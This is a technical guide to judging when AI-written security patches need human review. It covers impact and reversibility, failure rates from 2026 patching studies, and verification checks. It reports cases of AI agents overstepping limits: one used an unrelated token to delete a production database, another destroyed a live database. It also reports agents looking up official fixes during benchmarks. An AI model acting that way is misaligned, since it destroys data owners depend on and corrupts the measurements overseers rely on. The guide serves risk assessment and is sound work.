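Five questions cover most of what determines L and l:

| Question | Lower impact | Higher impact |
|---|---|---|
| What depends on the code? | One internal tool | A library that many services use |
| Does it touch login, permissions, cryptography, payments or data deletion? | No | Yes |
| How many files change? | One or two, in one component | Many, across several components |
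| Does it alter stored data or a public interface? | No | It rewrites records, or changes what outside programs receive |
| Does reverting restore the earlier state? | Yes, within minutes | No, or only from backups |

A change to a shared library can break services whose developers have never heard of the patch. An agent should therefore know, before changing a system, which services depend on it and what would happen to them if the change failed. The product chief of Mondoo, a security vendor, gives this advice in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*.

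The functions in the second question are listed separately because their failures are both very harmful and hard to notice. A broken permission check may let people in without producing an error message. Stored data and public interfaces are a different problem because the effects of changing them spread beyond the code. Once customers' programs have adapted to a new response format, going back to the old one can break them again.

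The number of files is the weakest of the five signals. It roughly indicates how far a mistake could spread, and Czarniak singles out automatic rewrites of authorization flaws that span several files as likely to break a program's logic. But the number of files mostly affects the chance that the patch is wrong, which the decision rule already counts in p.

A team can use software to answer several of these questions without relying on the agent that wrote the patch. A build system usually records which components depend on which, and a changed file's location often shows what the file does. GitLab lets teams adjust the severity of a vulnerability by file path, and a similar rule could raise the impact level of any patch in the login or payments directories. To answer the last question, someone has to apply the patch to a copy of the system, revert it and compare the result with the original.

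### Why reversibility matters more than size

In the dependency example, a bad update cost only $5,450 on average because someone would usually notice the problem and reverse it cheaply. Suppose the update also converts stored records to a new format and destroys the old ones. The team could no longer reverse the update after noticing a problem, so l would rise from $500 to $50,000, the same as L, and the average loss would rise to $50,000. Review would then prevent an expected $600 of loss at a cost of $400, so the team should review the update before merging it.

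By contrast, if a patch were much longer but fully reversible, and its length doubled the chance of error from 2% to 4%, review would prevent only about $131 of expected loss. Merging without review would still be better. A one-line command that deletes old records can need more caution than 400 lines that change how a program draws a chart.

Reverting a security patch reopens the vulnerability, and if the fix was public, attackers may have studied it in the meantime. The team should add the expected loss from this exposure to l. For the login fix, another two days of exposure would add $100,000, but this raises the average loss from a bad patch by less than 1% because most of that average comes from the $5 million loss from an unnoticed failure. The added loss matters more for patches whose failures tend to be visible and inexpensive.

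Teams can often make a change reversible by splitting it into steps. The agent's patch might stop the program from using the old records but leave them in place. A person can then approve the deletion a month later, once it is clear nothing needs them.

#### The PocketOS deletion

A database deletion in April 2026 shows how quickly an action with no undo can cause serious harm, though it involved no security patch or merge. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, describes the incident at PocketOS, which makes business software for car-rental companies. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume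 held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

The agent could do this because it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes, according to his post as quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

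Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately, as a Railway engineer explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The deletion also made the customer's backups appear to be gone. Railway, which keeps separate disaster backups off site, later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the API.

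PocketOS got its data back, but Crane described 30 hours of disruption, and for much of that time he did not know whether recovery was possible. A team that relies on backups should include the hours of lost business in l and practise a restoration before it counts a change as reversible. It should also check whether changes made through the agent's route can be undone, since that route may lack the undo button that engineers see.

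Another deletion, in July 2026, ended worse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In both cases, the potential loss depended on the agent's credentials, which allowed far more than the task required. A patching agent that can reach production systems needs an impact score for that access as well as for its patches. The TechRadar article recommends never giving production credentials to an agent that works in staging.

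### Turning the answers into dollar levels

Few teams can estimate L to the nearest thousand dollars, but most can probably place a patch within a range ten times as wide at the top as at the bottom. The ranges below are invented for a mid-sized company:

| Level | Loss if nobody notices in time (L) | Typical patch |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under $10,000 | A fix to an internal reporting tool that stores nothing |
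| Moderate | $10,000 to $100,000 | A minor library update on an internal service |
| High | $100,000 to $1 million | A change to how the company calculates invoices |
| Severe | Over $1 million | A change to customer login, permissions or payments |

To assign a patch an impact level, the team describes a realistic failure and estimates how long it would last. Suppose a company sends 1,000 invoices a day and a bad patch makes each one $40 too low. If nobody notices for three weeks, the loss is $840,000, so the patch's impact level is high. If someone notices after an hour, about 42 invoices have gone out and the loss is roughly $1,700, plus the staff time to correct them.

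The most serious answer on the checklist should set the level. Averaging would let a small change to the login system be rated moderate because it touches one file and doesn't alter stored data. If reverting the patch would not restore the earlier state, the team can raise the level by one. This roughly matches the ninefold increase in the dependency example, and a team with better figures should use those instead.

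Czarniak mentions a more formal method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), for expressing the impact on a system in money. He cautions that it requires accurate, continually updated financial data, which many companies struggle to maintain. Broad levels need less precision, but the estimates still have to come from people who know what a failure would cost:

- The business owner of each system describes what stops working when it fails and who is affected.
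- Finance converts that into dollars and approves the ranges.
- Operations estimates how long a restoration takes, preferably from a rehearsal.
- Legal or compliance staff add the cost of notifying customers, penalties and breached contracts.

The security team can supply h and B, but it should not set L alone. Managers often judge security teams by how many vulnerabilities remain open, which gives the teams a reason to underestimate the harm from a hasty fix. System owners answer for outages, so they have the opposite incentive and may rate every change as severe. Finance has less stake in either result and can settle disagreements. In TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, Omdia analyst Theresa Lanowitz recommends a written responsibility matrix, so that nobody has to work out during an emergency who approves a patch. The matrix can also name who signs off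 each impact level, and the merge gate can apply a different approval rule to each.

### When the inventory is out of date

All these answers depend on knowing which systems exist, what they do and what relies on them. Companies usually keep this information in an inventory, often called a configuration management database, which becomes outdated as engineers add services and change connections. A service that began as an experiment may now process customer orders while the inventory still lists it as a test system. An agent that relies on that record would treat a high-impact patch as a low-impact one. Connecting the agent to internal documents may not help, since Czarniak warns that it can retrieve an outdated diagram and rely on a protection that no longer exists.

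He recommends correcting the inventory with live discovery tools, which scan networks and cloud accounts for running systems. CISA's directive requires similar work from federal agencies, which must continuously identify every system that outsiders can reach and label it by organisation, environment, exposure and type, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Such labels help with h and B, but they do not show which other services depend on a system. A team can look for those dependencies in recent network traffic and the build system's record of shared code.

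Until someone has checked a doubtful record, the merge gate should assign the patch to the severe level. The team should also assume that the vulnerable system is exposed to the internet and needs protection quickly. Sending the patch to the back of the review queue would guard against a bad patch but leave the system vulnerable for longer. A better response is to put a temporary block in place, if one is available, and ask an engineer to find out what the system does and who can reach it. That usually takes much less time than reviewing the patch, and the corrected record can be used for the next patch to the same system. Records should also expire, perhaps after 90 days without confirmation from a discovery tool or the system's owner, so that an old entry cannot keep a patch in the low level indefinitely.

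## How often AI-written security patches are wrong

Besides impact, the error probability, p, decided both worked cases. The dependency update was worth merging without review if p was below about 12%, and the login fix only if p was below about 4.8%. Several groups tested agents' patches in 2026 and found failure rates from about 29% to 74%. A team that put any of those rates straight into the formula would send nearly everything to review. But the rates count every patch an agent produced, including many that a sensible pipeline would reject, and the researchers disagree about what counts as a fix.

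### The 1Password study

The highest failure rate comes from Off-by-1 Labs, the research group of the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 patch six vulnerabilities in open-source software. They chose hard vulnerabilities whose official fixes each touched several files, functions or code paths. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. One, "Copy Fail", is a Linux flaw that lets someone with an ordinary account take over the machine. Another lets an attacker run code on an Exim mail server without logging in.

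The researchers tested each model in three modes: a single attempt, revision with the help of a validator, and free exploration. For each vulnerability, they used nine prompts that differed in style, completeness and accuracy. They collected 20 patches for every combination of mode and prompt, which made 540 per vulnerability from each model and 6,480 in all. They then excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

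Each of the two models graded its own patches in a fresh session and then the other model's, using the official fix as the baseline. The reported figures average the two grades. The first two rows below come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), and the rest come from the breakdown in TechRadar's *Shock horror* (2026).

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
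|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new one | 2.2% |

Patches in the second row might reject valid input as well as malicious input, or replace a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. These patches are also bad, and counting them brings the failure rate to 74%.

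This figure is less precise than the number of patches suggests, because the study covers only six flaws, and twenty attempts at one flaw from one prompt are close to being repeats. 1Password reports that the share of clean fixes varied considerably among the flaws, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the average substantially.

### The dispute over the grades

On 15 September the security consultancy Trail of Bits published a review titled *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. The firm had a stake in the matter because it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, and Mierczuk and colleagues had used two of that project's patches as a case study in the limits of AI patching. Hussain (2026), a former Trail of Bits employee, reports in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Mierczuk and both colleagues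 had also come to 1Password from the firm.

Hussain also complains that the paper contains arithmetic mistakes, leaves out the asterisks that a diagram's caption refers to, and claims there was very little earlier work, although Meta had already published a patching benchmark. These are reasons to check the paper's numbers, but they don't show whether models patch better or worse than it reports.

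flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, bears more directly on the figures. It quotes the paper's own finding that the automated grades matched the researchers' human grades only 65.9% of the time. If that sample was typical, and every mismatch was a clean patch marked as faulty, the true share of clean fixes would be about 60% instead of 26%. If every mismatch ran the other way, it could be close to zero. The errors presumably cancel to some extent, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how far.

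The specific errors Ottenheimer cites made the models look better than they were. The official fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a miscount by one), which the Linux maintainers corrected in their next change. The graders used the faulty version as their answer key. Of 783 Copy Fail patches, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught 24 of them. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to as much as 8%. For the Chrome flaw, around 40% of the patches that used the right overall design moved the vulnerability into another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of those as clean.

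The test conditions may have made the patching tools perform worse. 1Password updated its work in October, and its article now acknowledges feedback that the constraints it chose "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". Those constraints included default tool settings, cost limits and prompts that could contain a wrong diagnosis or a wrong fix. 1Password also raises the question of whether stronger verification would change the outcome, and the article's new title limits the subject to complex, novel vulnerabilities. The article does not name Trail of Bits, and it keeps the 26% figure. In the original paper, the researchers predicted that models would fail to fix a flaw or add a new one more than 30% of the time, but the article gives nearly the opposite hypothesis, that models would succeed more than 67% of the time.

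Ottenheimer also objects that the study has no human baseline. He points to two defective human fixes in the paper, the Linux one and one for the web server freenginx. Two cases cannot establish a rate, particularly when they drew interest because they were defective. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a somewhat better comparison. It had maintainers of open-source projects judge patches for general programming tasks, and they accepted only 68% of the reference patches, which the benchmark treats as correct answers. Some rejections may have been about style, and few of the tasks may have involved security. Still, a strict enough grader will fail a lot of human work, so 74% should not be read as the gap between a model and a competent engineer.

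### When the exploit stops working but the flaw remains

Much of the difference between published rates comes from the definition of "fixed". The 1Password patches alone yield four success rates:

| What counts as fixed | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| The original vulnerability is closed | 48.4% |
| It is closed and no new one appears | 46.1% |
| As above, and other behaviour is unchanged | 26.0% |
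| As above, and the underlying cause is gone | About 17% |

The last row excludes patches that 1Password calls fragile, which block the route to a dangerous operation but leave the operation in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, user input could reach a component that evaluated it as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input, which stopped the exploit they had seen. A sound fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one, so that no input could do harm. A team that merges a fragile patch is relying on nobody finding an input that the patch fails to cover.

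(In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet gives the 17% as a share of the clean fixes. It is more likely a share of all patches. More than a third of the working fixes were fragile, and two-thirds of 26% is about 17%.)

Researchers at Northwestern University tested AI-written patches for 112 security bugs in 84 C, C++, Go and Rust projects. They graded the patches with tests that developers had added when fixing the bugs, rather than with a model. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that the newest model they tried, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash were therefore wrong by the maintainers' standard.

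A wrong patch can pass a project's existing tests, as a bug in the programming language PHP shows. One patch corrects the logic, as PHP's maintainers did. Another raises an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which prevents the crash but also breaks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches pass PHP's existing tests, and only the test the maintainers wrote for this fix distinguishes them. The researchers call a patch that hides a flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because the development team believes the problem is solved.

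Shen, Li, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) reported worse results in *PatchBench*, which used 213 patching tasks in C and C++. After replaying the exploit, they ran further checks on each patch's security and the program's behaviour. Vaughan (2026), in an article also called *PatchBench*, reports that counting every patch that stopped the exploit as a success inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. This means that only about 55% of those patches were correct.

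Strict tests also reject some correct fixes. In the Northwestern study, the benchmark recorded one agent's correct fix as a failure because the agent had also written a test that clashed with the maintainers' test file. Gatti built a small benchmark, CVE-Bench, from 20 real vulnerabilities and found that five of his tests were rejecting valid fixes. Correcting them raised the five models' solve rates by 3 to 7 percentage points. CVE-Bench uses Python's standard testing tool, so it is closer to ordinary web software than the C and C++ studies are, but with only 20 vulnerabilities, each one accounts for five percentage points of the solve rate.

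### Fixes the agent already knew

The official fix for an old open-source vulnerability is public, so an agent can score well by recalling it or looking it up. The Northwestern researchers caught agents looking up answers. One with web access fetched the official fix within its first four tool calls. Another searched the project's history, found an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. In an early version of the test setup, a third read a configuration file that pointed to the answer. Gatti gave his agents no command-line access, partly to prevent such lookups.

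Blocking web access doesn't stop an agent from recalling a fix that was in its training data. 1Password dealt with this by using very recent flaws, which limited it to six. Shen and colleagues used two techniques that work on older flaws. Transplanting moves a known vulnerability into different code, and mutation alters the code around it, so a remembered patch should no longer fit. Their agents otherwise had favourable conditions, with the whole repository, a working exploit, the commands to compile and run the program, and a report from a sanitizer, which detects memory errors as they occur. According to Vaughan's headline, agents had memorised one in four of their fixes.

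A benchmark built from famous old bugs will overstate how well an agent patches a company's private code, because that code has no public fix to remember. If the flaw is in a popular library, however, a competent engineer would find the upstream fix, and the Northwestern researchers make the same point about the agent that searched the project's history. A team could reasonably let an agent do this in production, provided that the team measures p under the same conditions.

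### Difficulty, guidance and effort

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports the most encouraging results. It tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from AIxCC, a US government contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 crashes (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). A year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had correctly patched 33 (52%) under the same evaluation.

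Part of the gap between 71% and 1Password's 26% must come from the choice of flaws. Team Atlanta's set covers various projects and vulnerability types, while 1Password selected flaws whose repair was spread across the code. Despite his objections, Ottenheimer agrees with the paper that, for such flaws, models patch the path that the exploit takes and miss a parallel path to the same bug.

Tim Jarret, a vice president at the security company Veracode, makes a similar distinction in an interview with CyberScoop. He considers SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command, easy to patch automatically. He says cross-site scripting, in which the input runs as code in another user's browser, can be exploitable in several ways and may need a person or more context to close off completely. This is a vendor's opinion, not a measured rate, but it suggests that a flaw with one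 entry point and a standard repair belongs in a different patch class from a flaw that attackers can reach by several routes, even if both have the same severity score.

Agents also write fewer clean patches when they start with wrong guidance. In the 1Password study, 31% of patches were clean when the guidance was correct and 15% when it was wrong. Other accounts of the study give different figures. Head Topics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* reports 24.7% with no suggested fix and 7.4% with a plausible but wrong one, and Ottenheimer quotes a fall from 65.0% to 15.2%. The accounts evidently group the prompts or the outcomes differently, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but in all of them wrong guidance cuts the success rate by about half or more. Head Topics adds that the models sometimes followed a mistaken instruction even after their own tool calls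 had contradicted it.

This matters in a pipeline where one agent diagnoses the flaw and another repairs it, because the second agent will base its patch on any confident misdiagnosis from the first. If a team tests its patching agent on diagnoses that its engineers have corrected, its estimate of p will be too low for live use.

Sometimes the missing information is basic. In the Northwestern study, telling the agent how to build and test the code took a paragraph of instructions and raised its success rate on the C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, more than the 14-point gap between Team Atlanta's best and weakest combinations. The same researchers found that a hidden background check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was making commands stall, which had looked like a weakness in the model.

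Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, may also explain some failures. 1Password ran ChatGPT 5.5 at its default medium setting and Opus 4.8 at its default high one. An average attempt, including automated validation, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. A company repairing its payments system could afford to spend a hundred times as much on a patch, but results at default settings don't show whether that would turn many of the failures into clean fixes.

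### From a failure rate to an error probability

A benchmark's failure rate covers everything the agent submits, whereas p covers only the patches that have passed the team's automated checks.

Let f be the share of an agent's patches that are bad. The checks stop a share s of those, and they wrongly stop a share w of the good ones. Then:

p = f × (1 − s) / [f × (1 − s) + (1 − f) × (1 − w)]

The top line is the bad patches that get through, and the bottom line is all the patches that get through.

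The Northwestern figures are enough to calculate both f and p when the only check is whether the crash has stopped. Out of 100 patches, 39 fail the maintainers' tests, so f is 39%. The crash check rejects 10 of those 39 and none of the 61 good patches. Of the 90 that remain, 29 are bad, so p is about 32%. The check removes only about a quarter of the bad patches because an agent that can run the exploit while it works will seldom submit a patch that doesn't stop the crash.

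With 1Password's much higher failure rate of 74%, p could be almost anything, depending on the checks. The table assumes that they never stop a good patch:

| Share of bad patches stopped (s) | Resulting p |
|---|---|
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 99% | 3% |

By the same formula, an agent with the Northwestern failure rate would need checks that stop 92% of its bad patches to bring p below the login fix's limit of 4.8%. An agent with the 1Password rate would need checks that stop 98%. Replaying the exploit stops a far smaller share, so either agent would also need other kinds of evidence.

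Ordinary tests are best at catching broken features, so the bad patches that pass the checks will tend to be those that leave the vulnerability open without breaking anything else. Users are also least likely to report these patches after the merge, so a team may have to lower its estimate of d as its tests improve.

### Choosing a starting value

For a team with no record of its own, the most useful published figures are the ones that already leave out patches that failed a basic check:

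| Source | What the patches had passed | Share still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern study, in Help Net Security | The crash has stopped | About 32% |
| PatchBench, from Vaughan's figure | The exploit no longer works | About 45% |
| Team Atlanta, best and weakest combinations | Probably the automated tests | About 20% to 40% |

The Team Atlanta row is partly inferred. The team reports a "semantic correctness rate" of about 80% for its best combinations, but 45 correct patches out of 63 is only 71%. Since 45 is 80% of about 56, the rate seems to cover only the patches that had passed an earlier stage.

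A team that repairs memory errors in C or C++, and checks little beyond whether the exploit still works, could reasonably start by assuming that p is about a third. With the review costs and catch rate from the dependency example, merging without review is then worthwhile only if a bad patch would cost less than about $2,000 on average. That rules out unreviewed merges for most code that matters to a business, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

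For flaws whose repair spans several files, the 1Password results justify a higher starting value, perhaps one half, which in most cases means review. A starting value for web applications is harder to find because their faults often cause no crash, and Gatti's 20 cases are too few to provide one. None of these studies measured routine dependency updates, in which somebody else has written the fix and the main danger is that the new version won't work with the program. For these updates, a team should replace the 2% in the worked example with the share of its past updates that it had to reverse or repair.

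Teams should replace any of these starting values with their own measurements as soon as possible. 1Password has released its tooling and suggests that teams run it on vulnerabilities they have already fixed, then compare the agent's patches with the known fix. The team must remove that fix and all later history from the agent's copy of the code so that the agent can't see the answer. People should also grade a good share of the results, given how often 1Password's automated graders disagreed with human ones.

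Newer models may do better than these figures suggest. On Team Atlanta's inferred measure, the share of wrong patches fell from about 38% to 20% in a year. But fixes for those 63 crashes may have entered training data during that time, which would exaggerate the improvement. The newest models in the 1Password study were Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, and the newest in the Northwestern study was Opus 4.7. Neither study covers Claude Opus 5, which companies were already running in July 2026, or anything released since. A team that moves its agent to a newer model should keep the old p until it has repeated the measurement.

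## What counts as evidence that a patch is right

At the failure rates researchers have measured, an agent can repair a login system without review only if checks stop more than nine in ten of its bad patches. No single check is likely to do that, so teams use several, starting with the easiest to run, and each catches some mistakes that the earlier ones miss.

A hypothetical server lets customers download reports by name, and it looks for each file in the folder `/srv/reports`. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so a customer who asks for `../payroll/salaries.csv` gets a file from `/srv/payroll`. This kind of flaw is called path traversal. An agent patches it by rejecting any name that contains `../`. But web requests can also carry those characters in an encoded form, `%2e%2e%2f`, and this server decodes names only after the new check. An attacker who sends the encoded name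 still gets the payroll file.

The table lists the checks a team could run on such a patch, with rough costs.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code builds | The patch is valid code | Any mistake in what the code does | Minutes of computer time |
| The original exploit fails | That one attack no longer works | The same attack in another form | Minutes, once the exploit exists |
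| Existing tests pass | The tested features still work | Untested features, and usually the flaw itself | Minutes to hours of computer time |
| A new test fails before the patch and passes after it | The patch changed the behaviour that the test targets | Anything the test's author misunderstood | Little, after someone writes the test |
| Variant exploits and fuzzing fail | The search found no other way in | Attacks that the search didn't try or couldn't recognise | A few dollars, or many hours of computer time |
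| Old and new versions agree on legitimate inputs | Ordinary requests get the same answers as before | Rare requests, and all attacks | Running two versions and judging the differences |
| A separate model approves the change | Another reading found no fault | Mistakes that both models make | Usually cents to dollars |
| A proof shows that a property holds | No input covered by the proof breaks the property | Anything outside the property or its assumptions | Often days or weeks of specialist work |

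### Building, replaying and testing

The report server's patch passes the first four checks. It builds, the original request fails, and the existing tests, which download ordinary reports, still pass. The agent also writes a test that requests `../payroll/salaries.csv`. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it would fail again if someone later removed the fix. But the agent wrote the test with the same misunderstanding it had when it wrote the patch, so the test doesn't request the encoded name.

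Replaying an exploit against patched code is informative only if the exploit runs. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent attacks another agent's patches. The system records whether the exploit worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive, for instance because the build failed or the test timed out. If it counted inconclusive runs as blocked, a patch that broke the test setup would look like a successful fix. The system also prevents the patching agent from editing the exploits and the attacking agent from weakening the program.

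*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a pipeline in which, after the exploit fails on the patched program, the agent also removes the patch and checks that the exploit works again. This makes it less likely that something else, such as a stopped server, blocked the attack. All 23 of the pipeline's patches passed. The paper cautions that this does not measure general correctness, and that the outcomes come from the agent's own transcript of checks that nobody reran. The report server's faulty patch would also pass, because removing it reopens the original route.

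Failing tests also need interpretation, because some tests fail now and then for reasons unrelated to the patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues rerun a failing test on the unpatched program and count the failure against the patch only if the comparison suggests the patch caused it.

Writing tests before the patch is one way to keep them from sharing its mistake. In *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents draw up a table of cases before any agent writes the patch. Some rows are inputs that the patched program must block, and others are legitimate inputs that must still work. For the report server, the table might list the plain and encoded payroll requests as inputs to block, and a request for `budget..final.csv` as one that must still work.

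### Attacking the patch

An agent told to defeat the patch may find an attack like the encoded name. Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ programs. In 41 runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. Some of those exploits may be the same attack in a different encoding, because the system doesn't check how different two exploits are. But a different encoding is enough to defeat the report server's patch.

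Each successful attack becomes a new requirement for the patching agent, and the cycle can repeat up to four times. The researchers then graded the final patches with handwritten attacks withheld from both agents. Patches written in a single attempt blocked an average of 78.1% of these attacks, while those from the repeated cycle blocked 84.7%. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09 using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which is still far less than the $800 of reviewer time assumed for the login fix. But 22 of the 98 patches that the system accepted still left open at least one route that the official fix closes.

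New exploits did not become noticeably rarer in later rounds. The chance of finding another was 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% in rounds one to four, although the last two figures come from only 15 and 8 runs. In four runs, the agent was still finding exploits when it reached the limit. A team that stops after a fixed number of rounds should therefore check whether the agent found a new exploit in the last round.

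Suppose the report server's agent revises its patch to handle the encoded name. The server now decodes the name, works out the full path and checks that the path begins with `/srv/reports`. This blocks both payroll requests. But `/srv/reports-old/salaries.csv` also begins with those characters, so customers can still read files in the neighbouring folder.

The maintainers of plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use in their builds, made this mistake in a check they added in 2016. They corrected it more than nine years later by comparing the path with the folder's name followed by a separator. Official fixes are therefore an imperfect standard for judging patches. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote at least one attack that the official fix did not stop. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps.

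Fuzzing searches more widely than an agent that writes one exploit at a time. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) used fuzzing to test patches for 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++. A patch first had to build, stop the original exploit and pass the project's tests. It then had to withstand every crashing input that a fuzzer produced in 12 hours by altering the original exploit. Three graduate students with experience in vulnerability research then judged each surviving patch without knowing which agent had written it. The table compares OpenAI's Codex with Kumushi, the researchers' own agent.

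| Stage | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Built, stopped the exploit and passed existing tests | 174 | 175 |
| Also survived the fuzzing | 153 | 152 |
| Also removed the underlying cause, in the raters' judgement | 119 | 129 |

Fuzzing eliminated about one patch in eight. Among the patches that passed, the raters found that 22% of Codex's and 15% of Kumushi's had only suppressed the symptom. A patch that leaves the cause in place may still block every practical attack, so those shares are not exact estimates of p. But if every patch rejected by fuzzing or by the raters counts as bad, fuzzing caught only 38% of Codex's bad patches and half of Kumushi's.

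A fuzzer also has to detect when an attack succeeds. The report server doesn't crash when it sends the wrong file, so the team would have to add a check, such as a monitor that stops the program whenever it opens a file outside the permitted folder.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The agent fixes the neighbouring-folder problem by adding the separator. It also makes the server resolve symbolic links (entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere) before comparing paths. Every known attack now fails. But the server also refuses to deliver the company's 2019 reports, because the company once moved them to another disk and left a link in their place. The existing tests don't catch this because none of them requests a report that old.

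Differential testing can reveal this kind of damage. The team sends the same inputs to the old and new versions and compares the responses. If the team replays a few months of customers' requests, the comparison will show that the new version refuses requests for the 2019 reports, and the agent can add the archive disk to the permitted folders.

Researchers have automated parts of this comparison. *SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, lists one tool, Rupair, that checks whether the patched and original programs are equivalent, and two, CrashRepair and PatchWeave, that use differential fuzzing, in which a fuzzer generates inputs for the comparison. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark from Meta (2025), checks AI-written patches with fuzzing and white-box differential testing, which can examine a program's internal state as it runs as well as its output.

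A security patch is supposed to change some responses, so when the old and patched versions respond differently to the same request, someone still has to decide whether the difference is intended. This is fairly easy for a customer's normal download but much harder for random input, where the old response may be part of the flaw. Some responses also differ every time because they include the date or a session number, and recorded requests can contain personal data. Matching responses are no evidence that the patch fixed the flaw, because a patch that does nothing would also produce them.

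### A second model as reviewer

A language model can check a change for mistakes that the tests don't cover. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a model judge that compares the original code with the modified code. The agent then corrects any faults the judge finds.

A model that reads the patching agent's explanation may repeat that agent's mistake. Shi and colleagues therefore give their reviewing agent the diagnosis, the code change and the completed table of cases, but not the patching agent's reasoning. At an earlier stage, another reviewer checks the diagnosis under the rule that "agreement among agents is not evidence". Each claim needs support such as a code location, a log or a test run.

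Averaged over three underlying models, their system resolved 79% of the 230 tasks in PatchEval, compared with 72% for OpenCode, the better of two general-purpose coding agents. On the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, it resolved 93% and OpenCode resolved 83%. These percentages compare whole systems, so they don't measure how much the reviewer contributed.

#### Abstain and Validate

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) at Google measured the effect of model reviewers more directly. In *Abstain and Validate*, they added two filters to an internal agent that repairs many kinds of bugs. They wanted to spare engineers from reading bad patches, and people still reviewed every patch that passed the filters.

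The abstention filter runs before the repair and uses only the bug report. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicts "success" or "failure", and the agent attempts the repair only if the probability of "success" is at least 50%. The best version of the prompt includes five signs that a bug is tractable, such as a clear problem and a precise location in the code. The researchers drew these signs from 50 other bug reports.

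After the repair, the validation filter discards patches that break the build or fail the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the bug report and the original source code and writes a specification of what a correct fix should do. In a second call, the model compares the patch and its test results with the specification and returns yes or no, with an explanation. Each "yes" also gets a score, which the filter can use to keep only the top quarter or top tenth of patches.

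Cambronero and colleagues tested the filters on three sets of bugs:

- People had reported 174 of them. The agent tried each one 20 times, and a patch counted as right if it passed a reproduction test that the agent had not seen.
- Another 198 were null pointer exceptions, which occur when a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. The agent had worked on these in live use, and engineers or the researchers judged its patches.
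- The last 50 came from sanitizers, and the researchers compared the patches with the known fixes.

The second and third sets went through only the validation filter. The results for the 174 bugs that people had reported show how much a team has to discard to get better patches. The last column gives the chance that a surviving patch is right, averaged over the bugs with at least one surviving patch.

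| Filters | Bugs left | Patches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention, then a "yes" from validation | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention, then the top quarter of validation scores | 25 | 35% |
| Abstention, then the top tenth of validation scores | 12 | 53% |

Without abstention, requiring patches to pass the build and existing tests raised the share of right patches from 11% to 14%. Requiring a "yes" from the reviewing model raised it to 16%, and keeping only the patches with scores in the top tenth raised it to 29%. The model rejected 58% of the wrong patches that had passed the build and tests when it had the written specification, but only 7% when it didn't. With the specification, it kept 76% of the right patches.

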